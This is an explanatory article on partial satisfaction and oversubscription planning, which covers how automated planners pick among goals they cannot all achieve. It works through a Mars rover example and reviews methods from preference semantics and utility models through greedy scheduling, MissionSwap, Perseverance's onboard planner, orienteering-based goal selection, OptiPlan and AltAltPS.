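# Partial satisfaction and oversubscription planning: how AI planners choose among goals that cannot all be achieved

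## Planning when not all goals can be achieved

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding a sequence of actions, called a plan, that leads from a known starting situation to a desired one. A planner is a program that takes a description of the starting situation, the available actions and the goals, and returns a plan. In the standard form of the problem, a plan must achieve every goal. In partial satisfaction planning, a plan may achieve only some of the goals, and the planner has to choose which ones.

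The principal is the person or organisation that set the goals and for whom the planner acts. To choose well among outcomes that meet only some of those goals, the planner needs some account of how the principal would rank them. Planning methods differ considerably in what they assume about this ranking and in how much of it the principal must write down.

### Classical planning

Classical planning, the standard form of the problem, greatly simplifies it by assuming that the planner knows the initial state completely, that each action has exactly one possible outcome, and that nothing changes except through the planner's own actions. A state is a full description of the world at one moment, usually a set of facts that hold then. An action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it can be carried out), effects (facts that it makes true or false) and a cost, which may stand for energy,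 time or money.

Keyder and Geffner (2009), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, define a planning problem with action costs as a tuple ⟨F, I, O, G, c⟩. F is the set of all facts, I the set of facts that hold at the start, O the set of actions, G the set of goal facts, and c a function that gives each action a non-negative cost. An action is applicable in a state if the state contains all its preconditions. Applying it removes the facts on its delete list and adds those on its add list. A plan π is a sequence of actions that leads from I to a state containing all of G, with each action applicable when it is applied. The plan's cost c(π) is the sum of its actions' costs, and an optimal plan is one with the lowest cost.

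*Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* (2004), by David Smith of NASA's Ames Research Center, gives a small example in which a Mars rover stands at location 0, with interesting rocks at locations 1, 2 and 3. The geologists' goals are a sample and a close-up image from location 1 (Sample1 and Image1), an image from location 2 (Image2) and a sample from location 3 (Sample3). Each sample takes 3 units of energy and each image takes 1. Driving uses energy as follows.

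| Path | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Driving from 0 to 1 has the precondition that the rover is at 0. The action deletes that fact, adds the fact that the rover is at 1, and has a cost of 4. Taking Sample1 requires the rover to be at 1 and adds the fact that the rover holds the sample. With four possible locations and four experiments that are each either done or not done, this toy world already has 64 states.

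The goal in classical planning is a conjunction, here Sample1 and Image1 and Image2 and Sample3. The plan that uses the least energy drives from location 0 to 1, takes the sample and the image there, then drives to 2 for an image and to 3 for the last sample. It uses 18 units, 10 of them for driving. If the rover's battery holds only 12 units, no plan achieves all four goals. A planner built for conjunctive goals then reports failure, because it treats a plan that misses one goal the same as a plan that misses all of them. It does this even though the rover has enough energy for three of the four experiments.

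### Why a plan may leave goals out

*Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Benton, Do and Kambhampati, 2008) lists three reasons why the best plan may satisfy only part of the goal. One is logical conflict. In the paper's running example, a truck carries three packages and four locations each need one, so the truck cannot supply them all, even with more fuel.

Another reason is that time or some other resource runs short. Smith's motivating cases were space telescopes, which receive far more requests than they can carry out, and rovers, which can visit only a few targets between one set of commands and the next. Telescope time is still scarce. For Cycle 6 of the James Webb Space Telescope, the JWST Observer News of the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) reported 3,639 proposals requesting 138,460 hours, with 7,700 hours available. In the previous cycle, astronomers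 requested 99,782 hours and the institute approved 8,009, according to STScI's *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (2026). A committee ranks these requests and the institute's director makes the selection. A planner that has to choose by itself needs some substitute for the committee's judgement. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya, 2026) considers shortages that arise later, when the budget shrinks after a plan has been approved and operators must decide which parts to skip.

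The remaining reason to leave out a goal does not depend on scarcity. A goal may be achievable and still cost more than it is worth, as when a rover must drive a long way to take one dull photograph. Even with a limitless battery, the rover might do better to skip the photograph.

Whatever the reason, the planner must choose a subset of the goals. Because each goal is either included or left out, n goals have 2ⁿ subsets. The rover's four goals have 16 subsets, twenty goals have 1,048,576, and fifty have more than 10¹⁵. A planner that went through them one at a time would have to solve a separate classical planning problem for each subset to find out whether any plan achieves it and at what cost.

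Choosing among goals is hard even when there is almost no planning to do. *In Search of Tractability for Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Katz and Mirkis, 2016) considers the case in which each goal needs a single action of its own and no action helps or hinders another. Choosing goals under a cost limit is then the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable selection of items into a bag of limited capacity. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the length of its description.

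### Soft goals and two objectives

To compare subsets, a planner needs more than a list of goals. A hard goal is a condition that every acceptable plan must achieve. A soft goal is a condition that is worth achieving but optional. Utility is a number expressing how much an outcome, or one goal within it, is worth to the principal. Keyder and Geffner allow both kinds of goal in one problem. The set G remains as the hard goals, and a function u assigns a positive utility to each soft goal.

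In most of the literature utility is additive. The utility of a state s is then the sum of the separate utilities of the soft goals that hold in it:

u(s) = Σ u(p), over all soft goals p that hold in s.

Adding up the values of separate goals means assuming, for example, that the principal values an image of a rock the same whether or not the rover also brings back a sample of that rock.

Write s_π for the state in which plan π ends. Two objectives dominate the field.

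- Net-benefit planning: maximise u(s_π) − c(π).
- Oversubscription planning: maximise u(s_π) subject to c(π) ≤ b.

The number b is the maximum cost allowed for a plan. Katz and Mirkis distinguish the two objectives by whether utility and cost must be comparable. Net-benefit planning assumes that they share a scale, so that a planner can subtract units of energy from units of scientific worth. Oversubscription planning does not need a common scale. Instead, the principal sets the bound, and cost does not affect the ranking of plans within it, so the objective does not favour the lower-cost of two plans with equal utility.

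If there are no hard goals, the empty plan, which has no actions, is always acceptable under either objective. Finding a plan is therefore trivial, and the only difficulty is finding a good one. The formal definition of oversubscription planning doesn't include a goal. Del Toro and colleagues define the task by its variables, actions, initial state, costs, utilities and cost bound, and a soft goal is any fact whose utility is above zero.

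### The rover's sixteen subsets

Suppose the geologists value Sample1 at 8, Image1 at 4, Image2 at 2 and Sample3 at 7. These utilities are illustrative and not Smith's. The rover need not return to its starting point. The table gives the lowest-cost plan for every subset of the goals.

| Goals achieved | Route | Cost | Utility | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | stay at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
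| Sample1 | 0–1 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Image1 | 0–1 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Image2 | 0–2 | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Sample3 | 0–3 | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| Sample1, Image1 | 0–1 | 8 | 12 | **4** |
| Sample1, Image2 | 0–1–2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Sample1, Sample3 | 0–1–3 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Image1, Image2 | 0–1–2 | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Image1, Sample3 | 0–1–3 | 13 | 11 | −2 |
| Image2, Sample3 | 0–2–3 | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| Sample1, Image1, Image2 | 0–1–2 | 11 | 14 | 3 |
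| Sample1, Image1, Sample3 | 0–1–3 | 16 | 19 | 3 |
| Sample1, Image2, Sample3 | 0–1–2–3 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Image1, Image2, Sample3 | 0–1–2–3 | 15 | 13 | −2 |
| All four | 0–1–2–3 | 18 | 21 | 3 |

Under the net-benefit objective, the rover takes Sample1 and Image1 and stops, with utility 12, cost 8 and net benefit 4. Going on to location 2 for Image2 would add 3 to the cost but only 2 to the utility. Fetching Sample3 would add 8 to the cost but only 7 to the utility. The rover therefore skips both goals even without a battery limit.

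With a cost bound of 12, oversubscription planning picks Sample1, Image1 and Image2, for utility 14 at cost 11. It includes Image2, which adds less utility than it costs, because the energy budget allows it. This plan would suit a principal who has no other use for the battery's charge, but one who wanted to save the charge for tomorrow would prefer the net-benefit plan, provided that the exchange rate between energy and utility was right. If a unit of energy were worth only half a unit of utility, the net-benefit objective would instead select all four goals, whose net benefit of 21 − 9 = 12 would be the highest in the table.

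Unlike utilities, the costs of goals cannot simply be added together. Sample1 alone costs 7 and Image1 alone costs 5, but together they cost 8, because one drive serves both. Sample3 costs 9 alone, 8 when added to Sample1 and Image1, and 7 if the rover has also been to location 2. So a planner cannot assign each goal a fixed cost and select goals by comparing that cost with their utility.

Raising the bound can also remove goals from the best subset. At b = 14, the best subset is still Sample1 and both images. At b = 15, it is Sample1 and Sample3, with utility 15 and neither image. At b = 16, it includes Image1 again.

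### Four kinds of planning problem

Domshlak and Mirkis (2015), in *Deterministic Oversubscription Planning as Heuristic Search*, classify these objectives by whether the planner must minimize the plan's cost or only keep it within a limit, and whether it must maximize the end state's value or only meet a required value. The four combinations follow, with the rover's result in each.

| | Cost is a preference | Cost is a constraint (b = 12) |
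|---|---|---|
| **End-state value is a preference** | Net-benefit planning: Sample1 and Image1 | Oversubscription planning: Sample1, Image1 and Image2 |
| **End-state value is a constraint** | Classical planning: all four goals, at cost 18 | Cost-bounded planning: no plan |

Formally, all four are cases of one model in which a quality measure Q ranks the action sequences. For classical and net-benefit planning, Q(π) = u(s_π) − c(π). For cost-bounded and oversubscription planning, Q(π) = u(s_π) if c(π) ≤ b, and minus infinity otherwise. The lower row of the table is strict because its utility function has the same finite value in every state that satisfies all the goals, and minus infinity in every other state. In this notation, a goal is hard if other utility cannot make up for failing to achieve it.

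If each state is a point and each action is an arrow whose length is its cost, classical planning means finding a shortest path from the initial state to any goal state. Net-benefit planning can be turned into the same task by adding an artificial end point and an arrow to it from every state, whose length is the utility forgone by stopping there. The shortest path to the end point minimizes the sum of action costs and forgone utility, and so maximizes net benefit. Soft goals therefore do not increase worst-case complexity, and Benton and colleagues note that net-benefit planning belongs to the same complexity class as classical planning, PSPACE (problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input). Cost-bounded planning also needs only one shortest path, followed by a check of its cost against the bound b.

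Domshlak and Mirkis found no such reduction for oversubscription planning. Their method is to find the shortest path to every state with positive utility, discard the states beyond the cost bound, and choose the most valuable of the rest. Because there are many target states, many of the techniques developed for classical planning do not apply directly.

Researchers have not always used these names consistently. Smith introduced "over-subscription planning" in 2004, and van den Briel and colleagues began using "partial satisfaction planning" the same year. Benton and colleagues regard the two as names for one problem, with Smith's term emphasizing scarce resources and the other emphasizing the trade-off between cost and utility. Domshlak and Mirkis complained in 2015 that authors were using "oversubscription planning" for several problems of different expressive power. Later work, such as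 *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) and *On the Computational Complexity of Partial Satisfaction Planning* (2025), mostly uses "partial satisfaction planning" for the family and treats net-benefit and oversubscription planning as its two members.

### Search trees and heuristics

For a problem of realistic size, the table of subsets is too large to write out, so planners search. The root of the search tree is the initial state. Each branch is an action applicable in the current state and leads to a node that records the resulting state and the total cost so far. The rover's tree starts with three branches, one for each drive out of location 0, and soon becomes too large to explore in full. When all goals are soft, the path to any node within the cost bound is an acceptable plan, and the planner keeps the best plan found so far.

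A heuristic is a quick estimate of what a plan can still gain, or what cost it must still incur, from a given state. Planners use it to decide which node to expand next and which branches to abandon. An admissible heuristic is never pessimistic, so a search that uses it to prune branches still finds the best plan. In classical planning, the heuristic estimates remaining cost, so it is admissible if it never exceeds the true cost. For example, the cost of the most expensive single goal is an admissible estimate. Here that goal is Sample3, which costs 9, while achieving all four goals costs 18. In oversubscription planning, Domshlak and Mirkis define the heuristic as a function h(s, b) of the state and the remaining budget. It estimates attainable utility, so it is admissible if it never falls below the true value.

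Suppose the bound is 12 and the search has already found the plan with utility 14. It now considers the node where the rover has driven straight to location 3 and has 6 units of energy left. A simple admissible heuristic adds up the utilities of all goals that the rover could still achieve if it pursued each one alone. Sample3 needs 3 units, Image2 needs 5 and Image1 needs 6, but Sample1 needs 8 and is therefore excluded. The estimate is 7 + 2 + 4 = 13. The true figure is only 7, because after taking Sample3 the rover has too little energy left for any other goal. Even the overestimate does not exceed 14, so the planner can discard the branch without exploring it.

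A search that underestimates the achievable utility could prune the best plan. In Smith's example, a rover starts at location 0 with 8 units of energy. If the planner adds up the energy each goal needs separately, 7 units for Sample1 and 5 for each image, only one experiment seems possible, and the utilities above give an estimate of 8. In fact, Sample1 and Image1 together need exactly 8 units of energy and have a total utility of 12. Smith built the choice of goals around a route-planning problem because it is difficult to estimate the energy needed for goals that share a journey.

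## Goals read as preferences, and schedules filled by priority, from 1991

More than a decade before Smith wrote about his rover, researchers were working on goals that cannot all be achieved. In the early 1990s a few planning theorists used decision theory to work out what a goal implies about the principal's preferences. The people who scheduled telescopes, satellites and aircraft mostly handled the same problem by filling schedules in order of priority.

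### Other things being equal

*Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) rejects the obvious reading of a goal, that the principal prefers every outcome in which it holds to every outcome in which it does not. Its example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good the bananas are, and whether it slipped on a peel along the way, and many of them are worse than many outcomes without bananas.

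On their own reading, a goal is something the principal prefers to have *ceteris paribus*, or other things being equal. Describe each outcome by two parts: whether the proposition γ holds, and a residual r that covers everything else the principal cares about. Then γ is a goal if, for every r,

(γ, r) ≽ (¬γ, r),

whenever both outcomes are possible. The sign ≽ means "is at least as good as". For the rover, Image1 is a goal if the geologists would never rather be without the image, given the same samples, the same other images and the same charge in the battery. The definition leaves open whether the image is worth the energy it takes.

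It also makes goals depend on which attributes are used to describe outcomes. Wellman and Doyle consider someone who prefers to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and prefers not to wear one otherwise. If "raincoat" and "out in the rain" are separate attributes, wearing a raincoat is not a goal, because the preference reverses when the weather changes. If the attributes instead allow comparisons only between outcomes in which the person is out in the rain, wearing a raincoat is a goal. One remedy is to build the condition into the goal ("if I am out in the rain, I am wearing a raincoat"). Another is to state the more basic aim of staying dry.

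With several goals, one outcome is at least as good as another if both have the same residual and the first achieves every goal that the second achieves. Wellman and Doyle prove that, if every combination of attributes is a possible outcome, goals alone support no other comparisons. For any other pair of outcomes, a preference order consistent with the goals can favor either one.

The rover's sixteen subsets of goals form 120 pairs. In 65 of them one subset contains the other, so the goals rank those pairs if all else is equal and leave the other 55 unranked. With ten goals the ranked share falls to 11 percent of pairs, and with twenty to about 0.6 percent. In practice all else is seldom equal, because each additional experiment uses energy and leaves less charge in the battery. If the geologists care about that charge, the goals rank none of the pairs among the sixteen lowest-cost plans.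 Assuming that more charge is better doesn't help, because that favors the plan with fewer experiments.

Suppose instead that the geologists have no use for leftover energy, and the battery holds 12 units. The goals now rule out all but two of the subsets the battery can power: Sample1 with both images, and Image2 with Sample3. The choice between them depends on whether the geologists, who will have Image2 either way, value Sample1 and Image1 together more than Sample3, and a list of goals doesn't include that information.

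Additive utility assigns one number to each goal. Some earlier authors had already given each goal a constant increment of utility, which Wellman and Doyle accept as consistent with their own definition of a goal. They object that this imposes regularities on preferences far beyond what people ordinarily mean when they state a goal. Later planning researchers mostly adopted additive utility anyway, so they assume much more about the principal than the goals imply.

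### Goals met in part or late

Peter Haddawy and Steve Hanks accepted that the principal would have to supply more than goals, but tried to keep the extra information manageable. They began this work in 1990 and presented the full model in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* (Haddawy and Hanks, 1998). The model covers requests that a classical goal cannot express, such as to fetch three library books but bring two if the third is out, or to finish by noon but accept a short delay. Planning research at the time rarely dealt with such requests. Haddawy and Hanks identified 67 papers on planning algorithms at three conferences between 1992 and 1996, and in 55 of them a plan counted as successful only if it achieved the whole goal.

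The model assigns utility to a chronicle c, a complete history of the world while the plan runs. In its additive form,

U(c) = k₁U₁(c) + k₂U₂(c) + … + kₙUₙ(c) + k_R U_R(c).

Each Uᵢ measures how fully and how promptly the plan achieves goal i. U_R is the residual utility, which covers resources such as fuel, money and wear on equipment. The weights k set the trade-offs among goals and between goals and resources. Net-benefit planning is a special case in which each goal is either achieved or not at the end of the plan, and residual utility falls in proportion to cost.

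For a goal stated in symbols, the principal lists the possible degrees of satisfaction and gives each a number. If the goal is to have block B on a red block, the values might be 1 if B is on a red block, 0.7 if it is on a block of another color, and 0 if it is not on a block.

Weights on time account for lateness. In one example, a truck should deliver four tons of tomatoes within 240 minutes, and a delivery after 280 minutes is worthless. The weight falls linearly over the forty minutes between, so a ton delivered in the last minute is worth a fortieth as much as one delivered in the first. Haddawy and Hanks obtain such numbers by asking the principal about gambles. They might ask what certain delivery would be as good as an even chance of four tons or nothing. A principal who answers "two tons" values two tons half as much as four.

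The general model assumes that the principal's preferences over levels of one goal, including gambles on them, are independent of the levels of the other goals and of the resources used. It includes terms that multiply the utilities of different goals, so goals may be worth more or less together than apart, but a single constant, determined by the weights, governs all of these interactions. The additive form assumes there are no interactions between goals.

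That still allows a request to have a truck both fueled and loaded by 7 a.m., where either half is useless without the other. Haddawy and Hanks treat the two halves as parts of one goal, with utility 1 if both hold and 0 otherwise. The principal must therefore identify which wishes interact before the planner starts. Two goals can conflict in the world even if their values are independent. If the only road to the depot is muddy, a truck cannot be both clean and at the depot, but the value of a clean truck may still be independent of where it is.

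Williamson and Hanks (1994), in *Utility-Directed Planning*, built a planner called PYRRHUS for a restricted version of this model. Each goal has a formula to make true, a coefficient for its value, and a decay function that equals 1 until the deadline and never rises afterwards. PYRRHUS thus partially satisfies a goal by achieving it late. Residual utility falls as the plan consumes more of any resource. Williamson and Hanks assume that the outcome of every action is certain.

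PYRRHUS starts from a plan with no actions and adds actions and ordering constraints step by step. For each unfinished plan, it computes the earliest time each goal could become true and the minimum resources any completion could consume. It combines these into an upper bound on the utility of every completion, which it uses as an admissible heuristic to prune the search.

Williamson and Hanks tested the planner on variants of 13 cargo-delivery problems, using six search rules written for ordinary planning, which looks for any plan that achieves the goal. Haddawy and Hanks report that the rules generally sped up the search for the best plan even more. The rules led quickly to a good plan, and the planner then used that plan's utility to eliminate others. Finding the best plan was significantly easier than ordinary planning when the deadline was so early that every plan missed it, and consistently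 harder when the deadline was late enough for any minimal plan to meet it. A likely reason is that under an early deadline each delay lowers a plan's utility, whereas under a late one many plans achieve the goal at full value and differ only in the resources they use. The test was small, with 13 problems in one simulated domain, but it shows that optimizing need not be slower than satisfying a fixed goal.

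### Filling a schedule in order of priority

Schedulers in practical use rarely had utility functions of this kind. A scheduler receives a list of tasks and decides which to include, when to carry them out and with which equipment. *Planning & Scheduling with Over-subscribed Resources, Preferences, & Soft Constraints* (Do, Zimmerman and Kambhampati, 2007) lists applications in which there are more tasks than the schedule can hold, including observations by the Hubble Space Telescope and satellites, satellite communications, and military airlift.

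The common method was greedy insertion. The scheduler sorts the requests by priority and goes through the list once, adding each request that still fits into the schedule and discarding those that don't, without reconsidering earlier choices. The principal supplies only a ranking of the requests.

Smith considers this reasonable for a satellite observing the Earth if the satellite cannot turn, or turns quickly, because the resources an observation needs then hardly depend on what comes before it. Even then, the method guarantees the greatest total utility only under further conditions, such as when all requests take equal time and any of them can fill any slot. Suppose a telescope has ten free hours. One request needs all ten and has a utility of 8, while two others need five hours each and have a utility of 7 each. Greedy insertion picks the long request, for a utility of 8, although the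 two shorter ones would together give 14.

Travel makes greedy insertion less reliable. With the rover's earlier utilities (8 for Sample1, 7 for Sample3, 4 for Image1 and 2 for Image2) and 12 units of energy, greedy insertion happens to find the best subset. It takes Sample1, rejects Sample3 because it would need too much energy, and adds both images for a total utility of 14. If the geologists raise the utility of Sample3 from 7 to 9, the scheduler inserts Sample3 first. That uses 9 units of energy and leaves too little for Sample1 or Image1. If the scheduler can reroute the rover through location 2 on the way out, Image2 still fits and the total is 11. If it can only add stops to the end of the route, the total is 9. Sample1 and the two images would still give 14.

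Whether this is a mistake depends on what the geologists meant by priority. If Sample3 matters more to them than any combination of the other goals, taking it first is right. A ranked list doesn't show whether they meant that, or only that Sample3 is the most valuable single goal.

### Retracting tasks to make room

A scheduler can also repair a greedy schedule. Laurence Kramer and Stephen Smith (not the David Smith of the rover example) developed a method for doing this for the US Air Force's Air Mobility Command. Their method, described in *Maximizing Flexibility* (2003), starts from a schedule filled greedily in order of priority and tries to fit in the missions that were left out.

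Each mission has a priority, an earliest pickup time and a latest delivery time, and needs one aircraft from one of several air wings. The aircraft flies from its base to the pickup point and returns to base after the delivery, so a mission occupies an aircraft from a given wing for the same length of time whatever else is scheduled. The scheduler therefore avoids the rover's difficulty with routes. But the greedy pass may put a mission with a wide time window into the only slot that a less flexible mission could have used.

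*Task Swapping for Schedule Improvement* (Kramer and Smith, 2004) describes the repair procedure, MissionSwap, which handles each unscheduled mission as follows.

1. Find the conflicts, meaning the periods within the mission's time window when all of a wing's aircraft are busy.
2. Retract one scheduled mission from each conflict, regardless of its priority.
3. Insert the new mission and protect it from later retraction.
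4. Try to put the retracted missions back elsewhere, beginning with the least flexible.
5. If one of them does not fit, apply the same procedure to it.
6. If every retracted mission finds a place, keep the new schedule. Otherwise restore the old one.

The important choice is which mission to retract in step 2. The max-flexibility rule picks the one whose duration is shortest relative to its time window, since it should be the easiest to place again. In the 2003 experiments on 100 problems, this rule placed an average of 42 percent of the missions that had been left unscheduled. A rule that measured how much of a mission's window was already in conflict placed 38 percent and took almost three times as long. A rule that only counted conflicts placed 30 percent. These percentages are not weighted by priority.

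The 2004 paper changes step 2 so that if retracting one mission resolves two conflicts, the procedure retracts nothing more for the second. This cut running time by 71 to 85 percent, depending on the retraction rule. It also improved the schedules by 3 to 11 percent, even though retracting fewer missions might have left fewer chances to rearrange the schedule.

MissionSwap needs no utilities because it accepts a new schedule only if it contains every mission in the old one and at least one more. By Wellman and Doyle's definition, the new schedule is at least as good, as long as the principal doesn't mind when each mission flies within its window or which wing flies it. This rule also means that MissionSwap never permanently drops one mission to make room for two others, even if the principal would prefer the exchange.

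### The planner aboard Perseverance

Planners that insert activities into a schedule without reconsidering those already placed are still in use, and one now schedules activities for NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. *Rollout of the Simple Planner* (Waldram, 2025) describes a flight and ground system that lets the rover adjust its activities when temperatures or battery performance are unexpected, or when an activity fails or does not end on time. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California operates the rover.

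The system addresses a problem that JPL knew from the older Curiosity rover. Operators on Earth must predict how long each activity will take and how much energy it will use, which is hard largely because durations and actual temperatures are uncertain (JPL, 2024). Operators therefore overestimate and add a margin, which can exclude activities that would have fitted. Telemetry from Curiosity showed idle time caused by cautious predictions of how long equipment would take to warm up (JPL, 2025).

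On Curiosity's 1,170th Martian day, operators dropped one activity of the rover's mineralogy instrument and shortened its weather station's observations to keep the predicted battery charge above its minimum (JPL, 2022). In JPL's chart, the predicted and actual charge differ by at most 20 percent. This difference indicates how much charge the margins could leave unused, which supports choosing activities on board, but it does not measure what Perseverance has gained by doing so.

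Operators mark each of Perseverance's activities as mandatory or optional, which corresponds to the distinction between hard and soft goals. They can also let an activity expand as far as resources allow, or supply a "switch group" of alternative versions that use different amounts of resources. Like Haddawy and Hanks's degrees of satisfaction, these options let a plan partly achieve a goal, but operators do not have to assign a utility to each version. Another presentation by JPL lists communication sessions as a separate type of activity and describes the limits that operators set, including the minimum battery charge that must remain when the next plan takes over. This fixed minimum reserves energy for the next plan, whereas a net-benefit planner would need to know the value of energy relative to science.

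The planner builds a new schedule when a plan becomes active, when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or ends sufficiently early or late, and when a timer runs out. It places activities one at a time and, to save computation, does not undo a placement to make room for a later activity (JPL, 2025). It therefore lacks MissionSwap's ability to retract activities, and on some days operators have to consider the order in which it places them. If the planner considers a long optional activity before two short ones, and the battery can support either the long one or the pair, it will keep the long one. Operators who prefer the pair must arrange for it before they send the plan.

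## Choosing the goals before the search or during it, 2004 to 2009

Greedy insertion and task swapping are poorly suited to goals whose costs depend on the route, as the rover's do. In 2004 two groups proposed general planners that could handle such goals. Smith's planner selected the goals before planning began. Researchers at Arizona State University built one planner that did the same and another that chose the goals during the search.

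### Costs estimated one goal at a time

Several of the best planners of the time estimated costs with a plan graph, which consists of alternating layers of facts and actions. The first layer holds the facts that are true at the start. The second holds every action whose preconditions appear in the first, and the third adds the effects of those actions. Facts never leave the graph, so it gives an optimistic picture of what the planner can reach. A single forward sweep then assigns costs. Facts in the first layer cost 0, and for everything else

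cost(a) = c(a) + Σ cost(p), over all preconditions p of action a,

cost(p) = the lowest cost(a) among the actions a that add fact p.

For Smith's rover, the sweep assigns each goal the cost of achieving it alone: 7 for Sample1, 5 for each image and 9 for Sample3.

These estimates wrongly limit a rover with 8 units of energy to one experiment, when it could combine Image1 with either Sample1 or Image2. Each estimate assumes that the rover starts from location 0. If the rover is already at location 1 with 4 units left, the estimates are 3 for Sample1, 1 for Image1 and 3 for Image2, and adding them correctly identifies the same two pairs. The sums are correct there because taking Image1 does not move the rover.

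Some planners corrected for shared actions by extracting a relaxed plan from the graph. A relaxed plan solves a simplified problem in which actions delete nothing, so a rover that drives from location 0 to location 1 counts as being at both. Smith thought that relaxed plans might improve the estimate for an individual goal but would not solve the problem of interactions between goals.

### The rover as a travelling salesman

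Smith addressed this by treating the choice of goals as an orienteering problem, a variant of the travelling salesman problem. Some cities hold prizes, and the salesman tries to collect as much prize money as possible with a fixed amount of fuel, without having to visit every city. For the rover, the fuel is the battery charge and the prizes are the scientific values of the experiments. The method adds the prizes together, so it assumes additive utility.

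To build the map, the planner first sets the cost of every location to zero in the plan graph, which leaves only the cost of each experiment once the rover is in place, 3 for a sample and 1 for an image. It then draws the locations as cities, joined by roads with the driving costs, and attaches each experiment to its location as another city. The road to an experiment has the experiment's cost, and the road back has zero cost. With 8 units of energy, the salesman can now drive to location 1 (4 units), collect Sample1 (3 units) and collect Image1 (1 unit).

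A solution to the orienteering problem only guides planning, because the map omits details that affect the plan. Taking a sample and taking a close-up image may both require the rover to deploy its arm, in which case one deployment could serve both. Some experiments need a certain angle of sunlight, and communication sessions occur at fixed times. Smith therefore passed the selected goals and their order to an ordinary planner, which worked out the steps.

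Factors other than location can also link the costs of goals. Suppose the camera needs 2 units of energy to warm up and then stays warm without using more. On a map of locations alone, each image needs 3 units, and the trip for both images appears to need 4 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 12. It actually needs 10, because the rover warms the camera only once. With 11 units in the battery, the planner would wrongly give up one of the images. Smith solves this by making each city a combination of a location and a camera status, such as "location 1, camera on". Samples do not need the camera, so each sample appears twice on the larger map, and the solver treats a visit to one copy as a visit to both to avoid collecting the prize twice.

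Smith calls the facts that define the cities the basis set. To find them automatically, the planner builds a relaxed plan for each goal and examines the plan's effects. For each effect, it sets the cost of that effect to zero, treats incompatible facts as unreachable, and recomputes the cost of every other goal. For example, Sample1's relaxed plan leaves the rover at location 1. If the rover is already there, the cost of Image1 falls from 5 to 1, Image2 from 5 to 3, and Sample3 from 9 to 8. If any of these changes exceeds a chosen threshold, the planner adds the rover's location to the basis set. Holding the sample doesn't change the cost of any other goal, so the planner leaves that fact out.

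The threshold matters because the map grows exponentially with the number of independent facts in the basis set. With four locations and one camera that is on or off, the map has eight cities before the experiments are added, and a second instrument doubles that to sixteen. If the basis set included every fact, the map would be the full state space and would give the planner no advantage.

Smith tested the method on simulated fields of 10, 25, 50 and 100 rocks, scattered at random over a 50-by-50-unit square. Each rock offered one to three experiments worth 1 to 5 points each, and three quarters of the direct paths between rocks were passable. On the large problems, the rover had enough resources to visit about a tenth of the rocks. The program solved the orienteering problem by beam search, which extends many partial routes at once and keeps only the most promising at each step. Smith kept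 25. Keeping fewer than 15 tended to lower the quality of the routes, and keeping more than 50 slowed the program significantly. The hardest problem took 0.3 seconds to build and solve.

The planner then received the goals one at a time, in the order of the route. It could reuse actions already in the plan but could not disrupt them, and it stopped when resources ran out or when it could achieve no more goals. Its plans typically earned 10 to 30 percent more reward than those of a greedy strategy. The advantage was greatest when the rewarding rocks lay far apart or when the rover had to pass many points with no reward. The greedy strategy did reasonably well in fields with many goals, and it did just as well as the other method once resources were plentiful.

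These results support the orienteering map more than they support the full method. The implementation did not construct the basis set automatically, and it handled only basis sets with one kind of fact, such as location. The experiments therefore did not test whether the planner could identify which facts connect the goals.

### OptiPlan and AltAltPS

The group at Arizona State concentrated on net benefit. Van den Briel, Nigenda and colleagues (2004) compared three planners in *Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning*. OptiPlan uses integer programming, AltAltPS selects the goals before the search, and SapaPS selects them during the search. The two heuristic planners, AltAltPS and SapaPS, produced plans about as good as OptiPlan's with a small fraction of the computation.

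Integer programming means optimising a linear function of whole-number variables under linear constraints. OptiPlan, which van den Briel and Kambhampati describe in *Optiplan*, combines it with a plan graph. A natural way to write the net-benefit objective has one variable x(a,t) for each action a and time step t, equal to 1 if the plan carries out that action at that step and 0 otherwise. Another variable, y(p), equals 1 if soft goal p holds at the end. The solver then maximises

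Σ u(p) y(p) − Σ c(a) x(a,t),

subject to constraints that allow an action only when its preconditions hold. In classical planning the goals would be constraints too. OptiPlan moves them into the objective, so the solver may leave a goal unachieved and merely forgo its utility.

The result is optimal only among plans of up to a chosen number of steps, where actions that don't interfere can share a step. If a unit of energy is worth half a unit of utility, then with the utilities from the earlier table (8 for Sample1, 4 for Image1, 2 for Image2 and 7 for Sample3), achieving all four goals is best, with a net benefit of 12. That takes six steps, because each of the three drives is followed by a step for experiments. A solver limited to five steps would instead return the plan for Sample1, Image1 and Sample3, with a net benefit of 11.

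Benton and colleagues later judged that OptiPlan did not scale as well as heuristic search. The researchers also tried to solve the problem as a Markov decision process, a model that assigns a best action to every state. This approach guarantees the best plan, but even state-of-the-art solvers failed on small problems.

AltAltPS avoids the exact calculation by building a set of goals greedily. It begins with the goal that has the highest net benefit on its own. It then estimates how much net benefit each remaining goal would add, treating actions already in the relaxed plan for the chosen goals as free, and adds the most beneficial goal. When no further goal would raise the net benefit, it turns the chosen goals into hard goals and searches for a low-cost plan that achieves them all.

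When the rover's energy use is subtracted in full from its utility, Sample1 is the only goal with a positive net benefit on its own, which is 1. Adding Image1 takes only 1 more unit of energy because the relaxed plan already includes the drive, and it raises the net benefit to 4. Neither Image2 nor Sample3 would add enough utility to offset the extra energy it needs, so the planner stops. It has found the best subset after considering a few combinations.

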